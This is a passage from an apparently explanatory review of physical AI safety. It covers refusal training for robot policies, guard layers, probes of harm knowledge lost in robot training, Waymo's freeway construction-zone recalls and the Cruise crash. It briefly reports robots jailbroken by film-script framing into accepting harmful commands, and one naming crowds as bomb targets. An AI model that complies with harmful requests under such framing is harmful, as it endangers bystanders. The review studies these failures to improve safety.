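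Liu and colleagues tested one VLA, with one training run per setting and only in simulation. The policy did worse than its average on one task, placing a bowl on a plate, where it still completed 27.5% of runs after a midway handover. The researchers also chose ordinary tasks as the forbidden ones. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to stop, but not whether it could work out on its own when to stop.

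Jang and colleagues had more mixed results when they trained one of their VLAs to hold still on empty or meaningless instructions. In all three training runs, the model touched nothing when given these instructions, but the arm stayed in place reliably in only one. The model still moved when the instruction described an impossible action. A simpler approach, adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, did not stop any of the six policies from moving.

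### Safety in the policy or around it

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train safety into the policy or enforce it with separate layers. Chen and colleagues lean towards training. They see the outside judge as a partial safeguard and expect robust safety to require changes to the policy itself. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also takes this approach, training VLAs under explicit safety constraints, much as the race car was trained with a limit on harm.

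The strongest evidence for training is the fall from 39.6% to 0.4% on the Franka, together with Liu and colleagues' finding that their policies stopped without dropping anything and kept nearly all their other skills. A trained policy also responds without delay, whereas the judge in HazardArena took about three seconds per verdict and was called only about every 20 control steps. Between calls, the layer used the last verdict, which might predate a child's hand reaching into the scene.

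Kim, Chen and colleagues object that when safety is built into the policy itself, nothing stops a wrong decision from reaching the motors. They want all commands to pass through two gates that the policy cannot bypass. A decision gate rejects plans that are inappropriate in context, and an action gate limits movements that are physically unsafe. Developers could test and update either gate without retraining the robot.

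Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, similarly argues for "safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

Some evidence for this view comes from people deliberately tricking robots. Barez and his colleagues found that AI-controlled robots rejected direct commands such as "hit that person" but complied when the request was framed as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for a bomb. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, conclude from the same weakness that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. The stove result also supports this view, though no one tricked the robot. The policy reliably refused the task when asked to do it from the start, but went ahead when it took over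 halfway through.

Barez also gives an example that shows how much information a separate safety layer would need. A robot pouring from a kettle uses the same tilt and path whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A keep-out zone around the child would prevent the burn even if the policy had not learned that boiling water is dangerous. But it would not stop the robot from pouring bleach into a mug while nobody is near. And if the zone always applied, the robot could never hand anyone a cup.

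To tell these cases apart, a separate layer has to identify what the robot is holding and what could go wrong, and current designs use another AI model for that. The system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) first reasons about the scene to write safety rules, then produces a plan that obeys them. The second stage can enforce the rules strictly, but it will have no rule about the bleach if the first stage doesn't identify the bleach as a hazard.

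Kim, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a guard built on an AI model may share training data with the policy it guards and make the same mistakes. HazardArena's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. After refusal training, π0 completed 0.4% of dangerous tasks, and the judge missed about 17% of dangerous scenes. If their errors were independent, both would fail in about 0.07% of cases. If the judge missed every scene where π0 failed, the rate would stay at 0.4%. We can't tell from the judge's overall miss rate which figure is closer to the truth.

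The case for separate safety layers is strong for limits on force, speed and distance, because enforcing them doesn't require the robot to recognise anything. When harm depends on context, both approaches rely on a trained model's judgement, and the disagreement is mostly about whether that judgement should sit in the policy or in a separate model. A separate judge is easier to test and replace, while a policy trained to refuse can respond at once. Using both makes sense if they make different mistakes, but neither has a good record on the hardest cases. Refusal training has no reported results on new kinds of hazard, and the judge missed a whole category.

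Stopping the arm is the easier part. In tests by Liu and colleagues, objects moved an average of 0.6–2.4 cm when a simple scripted command told the arm to hold still, compared with 1.5–4.8 cm under the trained policy. Holding still was safe in all of their tasks, but it is not always safe. Kim, Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A guard with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. They propose that the guard instead widen the zone around the child from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, slow the arm down and send it to a surface farther away. They have not tested this on a robot.

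## What robot training does to a model's knowledge of harm

The policies that pushed forks into power sockets started out as VLMs. Their web data probably included many warnings about forks and sockets, but the arms' behaviour did not reflect them. Robot training may have erased this knowledge, or the policy may still have it but no longer use it. Or the knowledge may never have been connected to movement, since a VLM learns to produce movements only during robot training.

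Each explanation predicts different test results and calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Can researchers find the difference between harmful and harmless inside the model? | Does danger change the model's behaviour? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Before the new training but not after | No longer | Protect or restore the knowledge |
| Kept but unused | Before and after | No longer, though it did in an earlier version | Repair the link from knowledge to action |
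| Never connected | Before and after | It never changed the robot's movements | Train on examples in which danger changes the movement |

### What VLAs forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Old and new abilities depend on the same weights, and robot training adjusts those weights to predict movements better, with no penalty for damaging other abilities. *Actions as Language* (2025) applies the term to VLAs that lose a VLM's general knowledge when fine-tuned on narrow robot data.

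In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), the VLM Qwen3-VL's score on POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. POPE uses yes-or-no questions to test whether a model can tell which objects are in an image, so random guesses would score far higher than 0.04%. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is a different problem from no longer recognising objects.

In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having robots answer by moving their arms. A simulated robot received a question and two pictures, and had to place a cube on the right picture. OpenVLA chose correctly 89% of the time on colours but only 46% on traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. The VLM it was built from scored 76% on traffic signs in a text version of the test. On most subjects, the original VLMs scored roughly 20 to 40 points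 higher than the VLAs.

Those gaps are approximate because the two versions of the test differ. PaliGemma, the VLM that π0 is built on, scored 47% on colours when answering in text, while π0 scored 86% when answering with its arm. PaliGemma must have contained more information about colours than its text answers showed.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) also found that OpenVLA had lost knowledge in nearly every subject except colour. It suggests that VLAs lose knowledge that is missing from robot data, and keep colour because it helps with control. If so, they may also lose knowledge of danger, since robot demonstrations seldom include dangerous situations. But all of these studies measured general knowledge, and the most safety-related topic they tested was traffic signs.

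### Looking for harm inside the model

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the knowledge has gone or has only failed to reach the arm. To find out, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. If $h$ is a list of activations, the probe computes a score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

and training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that harmful inputs get higher scores than harmless ones. The model itself does not change. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

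Kachaev and colleagues trained probes to pick the right picture. The best probe on the VLM part of π0 was right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the best probe on the part that produces movement. Some of the knowledge was still in the model, but less of it reached the part that produces movement. In Magma, a VLA trained on robot data together with ordinary image-and-text data, the figures were 75% and 73%.

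Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, used probes to look for harm. They took five ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on a stove, and added a reason to each instruction. They used four kinds of reason: harmless, implied harm, harm stated as a fact, and an openly stated harmful intention. The task, objects and scene stayed the same across all four. They ran the π0.5 model 175 times with each kind.

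They also trained probes on two pairs of models, each a VLM and a VLA derived from it. They trained the probes to separate announced harm from harmless reasons on four tasks, then tested them on the fifth. The probes scored almost perfectly on the VLMs.

| Purpose given for the task | Runs π0.5 completed | Fall in AUROC, Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT | Fall in AUROC, PaliGemma to π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
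| Harmless | 97.1% | – | – |
| Harm implied | 95.4% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Harm stated as a fact | 96.6% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Harm announced | 95.4% | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The stated purpose made no visible difference to how often π0.5 completed its task; the highest and lowest completion rates are only three runs apart. But the probes did worse on both VLAs than on the VLMs, especially when the harm was only implied.

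Forgetting cannot fully explain π0.5's behaviour. When the instruction stated the harm, a probe could still detect it almost as well as before robot training, yet the robot completed the task just as often. Even if robot training had preserved all of PaliGemma's knowledge, π0.5 might have behaved the same way.

The fall in probe scores is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. A classifier based only on which words an instruction contained scored 0.97 to 1.00, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary. Human readers saw harmful intent in only 82% of the implied versions they checked, which also suggests that a nearly perfect probe relied partly on word cues. Karne and Balaji reply that word cues cannot explain the fall, because every model received the same text. This is true, but robot training may have weakened the model's record of all words that don't matter for the task,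 whether or not they concern harm. Karne and Balaji suggest testing with harmful and harmless instructions that use the same vocabulary.

They also note that the information could survive in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or in layers they did not search. They left out the first quarter of the layers, where probes mostly pick up individual words. The study covers one simulated kitchen, five tasks and two VLAs. Both VLAs had also been trained further on the benchmark's own tasks, so that last step could have caused the fall, rather than robot training in general.

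### Chat models that refuse less

The clearest case of a model keeping knowledge but not using it comes from chat models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers applied probes trained on the original models, unchanged, to the new versions.

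At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few steps later, at the last position before the answer begins. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions that refused less, compared with 87% in those that refused about as often as before.

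The requests a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. Fine-tuning had therefore left the distinction in place but changed the model's state just before it answered. Cao and colleagues do not claim that this change caused the model to comply. Their probes were also less accurate on requests from other collections. On those requests, the versions that refused less kept a median of 84% of the original gap even at the end of the request.

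This study measured safety, but only in text and after light training, usually on 1,600 examples. Robot training is often much heavier and could erase the safety that survived here. Training on examples of a model following general instructions usually weakened refusal, while training on maths problems and medical questions mostly did not. This seems relevant to robots, because nearly all robot demonstrations also show an instruction being carried out.

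Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, also measured safety, but after training on harmful data. They fine-tuned a small VLM on 1,500 racially biased answers about photographs of faces, then asked it unrelated questions. Another model rated the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average rating for questions with images rose from 1.37 before the training to 70.71 after it. For text-only questions, the average after training was 41.19.

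With a lighter form of fine-tuning, the text score was only 1.19, while the image score was 39.12. A developer who tested that model only in text would have missed most of the damage, which matters for robots that act on camera images. But the experiment involved no robot actions, and it does not show that harmless demonstrations have the same effect.

### A car that detects an obstacle and hits it

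Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, show how to directly test the link between knowledge and movement, using Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 58.1% of the model's planned paths hit the obstacle.

This could have happened because the model had not registered the obstacle, because it could not produce a safe path, or because the obstacle had too little influence on the path. The researchers tested each possibility:

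1. They trained a linear probe on scenes that were identical except for the obstacle. Its AUROC was 0.998, so the obstacle was present in the model's internal state.
2. They changed one input at a time and measured how far the plan moved. Removing the record of the car's recent speed changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras.
3. They left the model's weights alone but pushed each path away from the obstacle while the model was generating it. Only 14.5% of paths then hit the obstacle, so the model was able to produce safe ones.

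The model's written reasoning had little influence on its planned driving either. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

The correction in the third test used the obstacle's exact position, which a real car would not have. In scenes at new locations, the researchers instead estimated the position from the model's own internal state. Correcting with this estimate cut the share of colliding paths from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% with the exact position, so the model already contained most of the information it needed to avoid the crash.

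This study measured physical safety, and an obstacle in the road is easier to detect than a harmful purpose. It also had no earlier version of the model, one more influenced by obstacles, for comparison, so it cannot show whether training weakened the link between obstacles and the model's actions or never formed it. For most models that control robot arms, it seems more likely that training never formed the link, because the VLMs they were built from had never controlled movement.

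In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) looked for a similar gap in three VLAs that control robot arms. They showed the models videos of household robots causing harm, such as starting a kitchen fire. When the harm became visible, activity changed sharply in the parts of the models that process images and language, but less in the part that produces movement. In most settings, the first movement was towards the danger.

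These results are consistent with a missing link but don't establish one. Accidents also involve a lot of motion on screen, and controlling for this reduced the measured change near the moment of harm to about a third of its original size. Vo and Phung did not test movements in calm scenes for comparison, and they do not claim that the models recognised danger.

### Restoring a VLM's knowledge

If robot training damages a VLM's knowledge, developers can try to put it back afterwards. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, merge the weights of a VLA with those of the VLM it came from. They subtract one set of weights from the other to get the change that robot training made, split that change into many separate components, and keep a different fraction of each one. For a single layer,

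$$\theta_{merged} = \theta_{VLM} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ is one component of the change. The fraction $\alpha_k$ runs from 0, which discards the component, to 1, which keeps it in full. Training adjusts only these fractions and leaves the two original models fixed.

On a standard test of questions about images, PaliGemma scored 53.8, π0.5 scored 8.2 and the merged model scored 48.7. The merged model also controlled a simulated robot about as well as π0.5 did. A plain half-and-half average of the VLM and VLA weights failed every robot task.

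Aissi and colleagues measured only general ability. Their method gives little reason to expect safer movement, because they chose the fractions partly by how closely the merged model's movements matched the VLA's own. A merged model might therefore explain why a stove is dangerous and still turn it on. The recovery also does not show that π0.5 had kept the knowledge, because merging brings back the VLM's original weights.

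Another approach is to prevent the damage during training. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, describe a robot arm that had learned to pick up a green mug. When they asked for a pink one, it still reached for the green mug 90% of the time. To prevent this, they keep a frozen copy of the VLM and penalise the policy when its activations drift from the copy's. They also train the policy to name the direction of the demonstrated movement from the same image it uses to act.

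In a simulated test that swapped the positions of objects, this raised success from 2.3% to 22.6%. Dalal and colleagues argue that training must both preserve a model's knowledge and make it useful for control. They measured only task success and generalisation, but the argument also applies to safety. As it stands, though, their method could not teach a robot to stop. Its only direction labels are up, down, left, right, forward and backward, and the training on those labels skips moments when the arm is nearly still.

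A more common precaution is co-training, which adds ordinary image-and-text data to robot training. The evidence for it is mixed. Kachaev and colleagues found that co-trained VLAs generally kept more knowledge, but those models also differed in other ways. In *TwinBrainVLA*, mixing the two kinds of data in equal amounts did not prevent the loss. Karne and Balaji found that probe scores for π0.5, a co-trained model, held up well only for announced harm. They suggest adding safety-relevant data to robot training.

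*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measures the loss of robot skills, not knowledge of harm, so it contradicts the evidence of forgetting less than it seems to. In its experiments, VLAs learned a series of tasks. They forgot almost nothing when training replayed a fifth of the data from earlier tasks, but without replay their success rates on those tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 points. The resistance therefore depends on replay, and it gives no reason to expect knowledge of harm to last through training that never mentions harm.

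The same study measured how quickly models relearn a task, which is another way to tell whether they have really lost something. After π0 had apparently forgotten a task, it regained its best performance in 6–10% of the original training steps. A small policy without pretraining usually needed more steps than it had the first time. π0 must have kept much of what it needed, even though it could no longer do the task.

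A similar comparison could help explain why, in Chen and colleagues' tests on a physical arm, refusal examples worked so well without lowering success on harmless tasks. If a VLA needed far fewer examples to learn to refuse than a policy without a VLM's knowledge, and also refused new kinds of hazard, then some of its knowledge of danger probably survived robot training.

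## Driverless cars that moved from city streets to freeways

Most of the failures so far happened in simulators or laboratories, where researchers could repeat them and change one thing at a time. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has had a comparable failure on public roads. After years of driving on city streets with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its cars then repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. A software update in June 2026 did not end the problem, and that November California barred the cars from its freeways.

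Most of the evidence comes from recall reports and regulators' statements. These are good evidence of what the cars did but contain little about why they did it.

### The same car on a different road

An automated vehicle's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions engineers design it to handle, such as road types, speeds, weather and the area on its map. It is a domain in the same sense as a simulator or a test kitchen.

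Waymo used the same software and sensors on freeways as on city streets and added tests on closed courses and in simulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025).

The driving task changed much more. At 25 mph, a car that detects a sign 100 metres ahead has about nine seconds before reaching it. At 65 mph, it has less than three and a half. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is nearly seven times as long at 65 mph as at 25 mph.

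Evidence is also difficult to collect on freeways. CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025) cites Pierre Kreitmann, a principal software engineer at Waymo, as saying that critical events are less common there, so the company has fewer chances to see how its system handles them. Waymo employees had been able to take driverless freeway rides in Phoenix since January 2024 (Waymo, 2024). Inside Autonomous Vehicles reported that by the public launch, the company had driven "millions of miles" on freeways with employees and invited guests.

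Three million test miles may include few rare situations. If a car meets a confusing lane closure once in every million freeway miles on average, it would meet about three in that distance, with a 5% chance of meeting none. Even three closures would cover only a few of the ways a crew can set out cones.

### Thirteen entries in five weeks

Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The first failures on record came five months later and appear in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

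On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Crews had planned all these closures in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it took steps to make its cars and staff more aware of closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The report mentions "other events" without describing them, so the true count may be higher than thirteen.

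Elliot Slade, one of the Bay Area passengers, described the ride to a local television station, and The Washington Times (2026) reprinted his account. Slade said the car "started freaking out" near a merge, then accelerated down the closed lane to about 70 mph, towards what looked like trucks and police. He and his fiancee could not reach anyone at Waymo. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood. The speed is a passenger's estimate, but the recall report confirms that cars could drive "at speed" in these zones.

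Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, every car in its fleet that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. It estimated that 100% of them had the defect, since they shared the same software. A fleet with identical software can make the same mistake seven times in a day, whereas after one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly.

Waymo owns all the cars, so it carried out the recall through a software update, which began on 16 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and enabled its remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

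### The failure returns

The next recorded events were eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two incidents that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that holds traffic back from something ahead. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

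The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November and made the order public six days later. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), and noted that the new incidents happened after corrective action had been taken over the May entries. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It kept driving on city streets and continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

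On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned officers directing traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already updated its software for hand signals, but at the end of November its only remedy for closed lanes was still to keep its cars off freeways.

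The record has thirteen entries over 37 days in spring and eleven over 39 days in autumn. These counts are weak evidence that the June update had no effect, because they don't include the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, or even the number of freeway miles they drove. Waymo had added Austin to its freeway service by November, so its cars may have met many more closures in autumn. There is also no public count for July to September. The update may have cut the rate of entries substantially, but the eleven in autumn show that it did not cut the rate enough.

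### Why a car might choose a closed lane

The recall report gives two possible causes. The software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or it failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo did not fill in the form's separate field for the cause of the defect.

If misplaced priorities were the cause, the car entered the zone to avoid a collision. Traffic next to a lane closure is often dense, with drivers braking and merging, while the closed lane is empty. If the software gives more weight to the risk of hitting another car than to the risk of crossing a line of cones, it will rate the closed lane as the safest place on the road. Moving into empty space is often a sensible way to avoid a collision on a city street, but on a freeway it can take a car at high speed towards workers on foot. Slade's description of a confused merge followed by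 rapid acceleration fits this explanation, although it would also fit a car that failed to register the cones.

Failure to recognise the zone is a perception problem. It better explains what happened in Phoenix, where the report states that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, the report gives both causes, joined by "and/or", and doesn't specify how many of the seven cars each one affected.

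The two causes need different remedies. Training on more pictures of cones would help a car that had missed the closure, but not one that had detected the cones and given them lower priority than the surrounding traffic. The June update addressed both causes, so it is unclear from the autumn entries which one remained.

Waymo could probably find out. Its records should show whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car moved into it. Engineers could also replay the scene in simulation without the other traffic. If the car then stayed out of the closed lane, misplaced priorities would be the likely cause. Cercola and colleagues separated the same two possibilities in their driving model by changing one input at a time, but no comparable test of Waymo's software is public.

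NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), describes a car that enters a closed zone and then continues at speed, which is a second failure. Even if the car had missed the first cones, it would still pass barriers, machinery and perhaps workers, and each would be a reason to slow down. The robot arm that refused to turn on a stove, but went ahead when it took over the task halfway through, had a similar weakness. Both needed a safe response to a situation they were supposed to avoid.

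The traffic break seems to be a separate problem. According to the recall report, the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it may not have covered a patrol car holding back traffic on an open freeway. Software that doesn't recognise a traffic break would treat the patrol cars as slow vehicles with clear road ahead, which drivers normally pass.

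### Whether this was a failure of transfer

The case resembles cross-domain safety misalignment. The cars could drive on freeways, where they held their lane, merged and reached their exits. The recall covers only freeway construction zones, which suggests that Waymo saw no equally serious problem with roadworks in town. However, the report gives no rate of such problems for either kind of road, so the two can't be compared directly.

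Even if the cars did handle city roadworks well, the public record doesn't show where the bad priorities came from. They could have come from city driving, where moving into empty road at 25 mph is usually harmless. The cars would then have relied on empty road as a sign of safety, which it no longer was on freeways. But Waymo could equally have introduced the problem while preparing the cars for freeways. Engineers have good reasons to give extra weight to avoiding stopped vehicles and hard braking at high speed, but too much weight could lead a car to enter a closed lane. In that case, later training or tuning would have weakened a safe behaviour the cars already had.

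"Training" may also be the wrong word, because it isn't clear whether the driving system learned from examples how to weigh one hazard against another or engineers set the weights by hand. The record also doesn't show how many closures Waymo's simulator contained, whether any combined widely spaced cones with heavy traffic, or what result counted as a pass. The simulated closures may have been too easy, which would call for a change to the simulator, or the simulation may have revealed the problem at a rate Waymo considered acceptable, which would call for a change to the decision to launch.

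### A flood that the car detected

A separate recall is a clearer example of a car recognising a danger but responding too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on "higher speed roadways".

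The car detected the water but didn't respond adequately, much like the language models that named a kitchen hazard and then proposed inadequate precautions. The reference to faster roads suggests that the car's response depended on the type of road. The report doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it, but a plausible reason is that a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. However, slowing down protects a car from water only if the water is shallow enough to drive through.

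Waymo first narrowed its cars' domain, using weather controls and map changes on the day of the incident to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It had not finished a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The freeway pauses also narrowed the domain. This approach has an advantage over retraining because it works even if the car never learns to handle the hazard, but it requires someone to predict where the hazard will be. Staff can put a planned ramp closure on the map in advance, and all six Phoenix entries involved planned closures, but staff can't map a traffic break that a police officer starts without warning.

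Failures can also persist in a domain where a company has a great deal of experience, as Waymo's did on ordinary streets. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. If one of those features made the cars set off early, a behaviour designed to help some road users was endangering others, which would fit the explanation based on misplaced priorities. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because cars were still passing stopped buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

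### The Cruise crash of 2023

A crash involving Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, provides firmer evidence that a safety behaviour can cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. California's DMV, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, found that the car had dragged her about 20 feet at about 7 mph.

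In its recall report to NHTSA, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise explained that its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software therefore commanded the car to pull out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor crash, because a car standing in a traffic lane puts its passengers and other drivers at risk. The Cruise car pulled over competently, but doing so caused harm because its software had misread the situation. Both causes that Waymo would later list for its construction-zone entries were therefore present in the Cruise crash, where a mistake in perception triggered a safety behaviour in a situation that made it dangerous.

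The conditions immediately around the Cruise car had changed, but the type of road had not, so this was not a failed transfer from one operating area to another. Cruise estimated that, without a software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving alone is unlikely to reveal a failure that rare, so engineers would have to think of the situation and stage it on a test track or in a simulator.

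### Eighty-two per cent fewer injury crashes

All of these incidents have to be set against a very good overall record. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, and regardless of who was at fault, its cars had:

- 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer)
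- 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer)
- 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (357 fewer)

The percentages and differences imply totals of about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,025 for human drivers, a gap much too large to be due to chance. According to Quartz (2026), some of the research behind Waymo's safety claims, including a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has also been peer reviewed.

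Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large benefit when they compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four areas. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile overall. In Austin, however, its rate was higher than human drivers'. The Austin figure may rest on relatively few miles, but it shows how an overall average can hide a worse result in one city.

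The same arithmetic applies to road conditions. If $w_k$ is the share of miles driven in condition $k$ and $r_k$ is the crash rate there, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

A condition that makes up a tiny share of the miles can have a very high crash rate and barely change $R$. Suppose that one Waymo mile in 100,000, or about 2,700 miles in all, was in a closed construction lane, and that the cars crashed there 100 times as often as human drivers do on average. That would add about one injury crash to Waymo's 185, and the 82% reduction would shrink by about a tenth of a percentage point. The average over three simulated floors hid the result on the slippery one in the same way.

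Crash rates also leave out dangerous acts that don't end in a collision, such as the eleven closed-lane incidents in autumn. Eleven incidents without a collision are statistically compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident. The true risk is probably lower, since many closed lanes have long empty stretches. But the uncertainty is greater than the calculation suggests, because several cars entered the same closure and their outcomes were not independent.

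The published averages may have little to do with freeway driving. Waymo breaks down its mileage by city, so readers can't tell how many of the miles were on freeways. Waymo explained in an earlier edition of the analysis that it used human crash rates for surface streets, meaning ordinary roads. The insurance institute's data end before the public could take freeway rides.

This gap makes it hard to judge the best argument against California's order, which is that the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. If Waymo is also much safer than human drivers on freeways, banning it will send some passengers into more dangerous cars. Human drivers enter work zones and hit workers too. The argument could well be right, but judging it requires a crash rate for freeways, and the 82% figure can't substitute for one.

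Unlike a passenger, who can weigh Waymo's safety record before getting into the car, a construction worker behind a line of cones has no choice about the risk and gains nothing from safer driving elsewhere in the city. The relevant figure for the worker is how often a car that reaches a closure drives through it. Before lifting the ban, California's DMV similarly wants proof, according to Potter, that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, which a low overall crash rate would not provide.

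## Whether a simulator can predict unsafe behaviour

Testing how a car handles lane closures on real roads, or how a robot handles a knife near a child in a real kitchen, is slow and dangerous, so developers would like simulators to supply most of this evidence. A simulator might predict which of two policies is better, which conditions are dangerous, or how often harm will occur, and its predictions can be accurate for one of these and wrong for the others. For example, if every simulated accident rate were a tenth of the real one, the simulator would still rank policies correctly but would understate the danger tenfold.

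### Robots inside a video model

Conventional simulators calculate motion from the laws of physics, and someone has to build every object in them. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested Google DeepMind's robot policies inside a video model instead. They started with Veo 2, which generates video from text, and fine-tuned it on recordings of robots. The result is a world model, which predicts what will happen given the robot's actions. It takes a picture of the scene and a planned sequence of robot positions, and generates the video the robot's cameras would record.

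Each test runs as a loop:

1. The policy receives an instruction and images from four cameras, one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist.
2. It outputs its next movements.
3. The video model generates the four camera views for those movements, as tiles of a single picture.
4. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next movements, and so on for eight seconds.

A person then watches the video and scores it.

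The researchers compared eight versions of a VLA on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the video model and on a two-armed robot. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

The researchers also tested unfamiliar scenes. An image editor changed the overhead picture to match a written description, and another fine-tuned version of Veo generated the other three views. The researchers then built the same scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would reduce success the least, a coloured cloth would reduce it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce it the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. That figure is imprecise because it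 is based on only four kinds of change.

The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials, but these comparisons measured only task success.

### A hand near the red block

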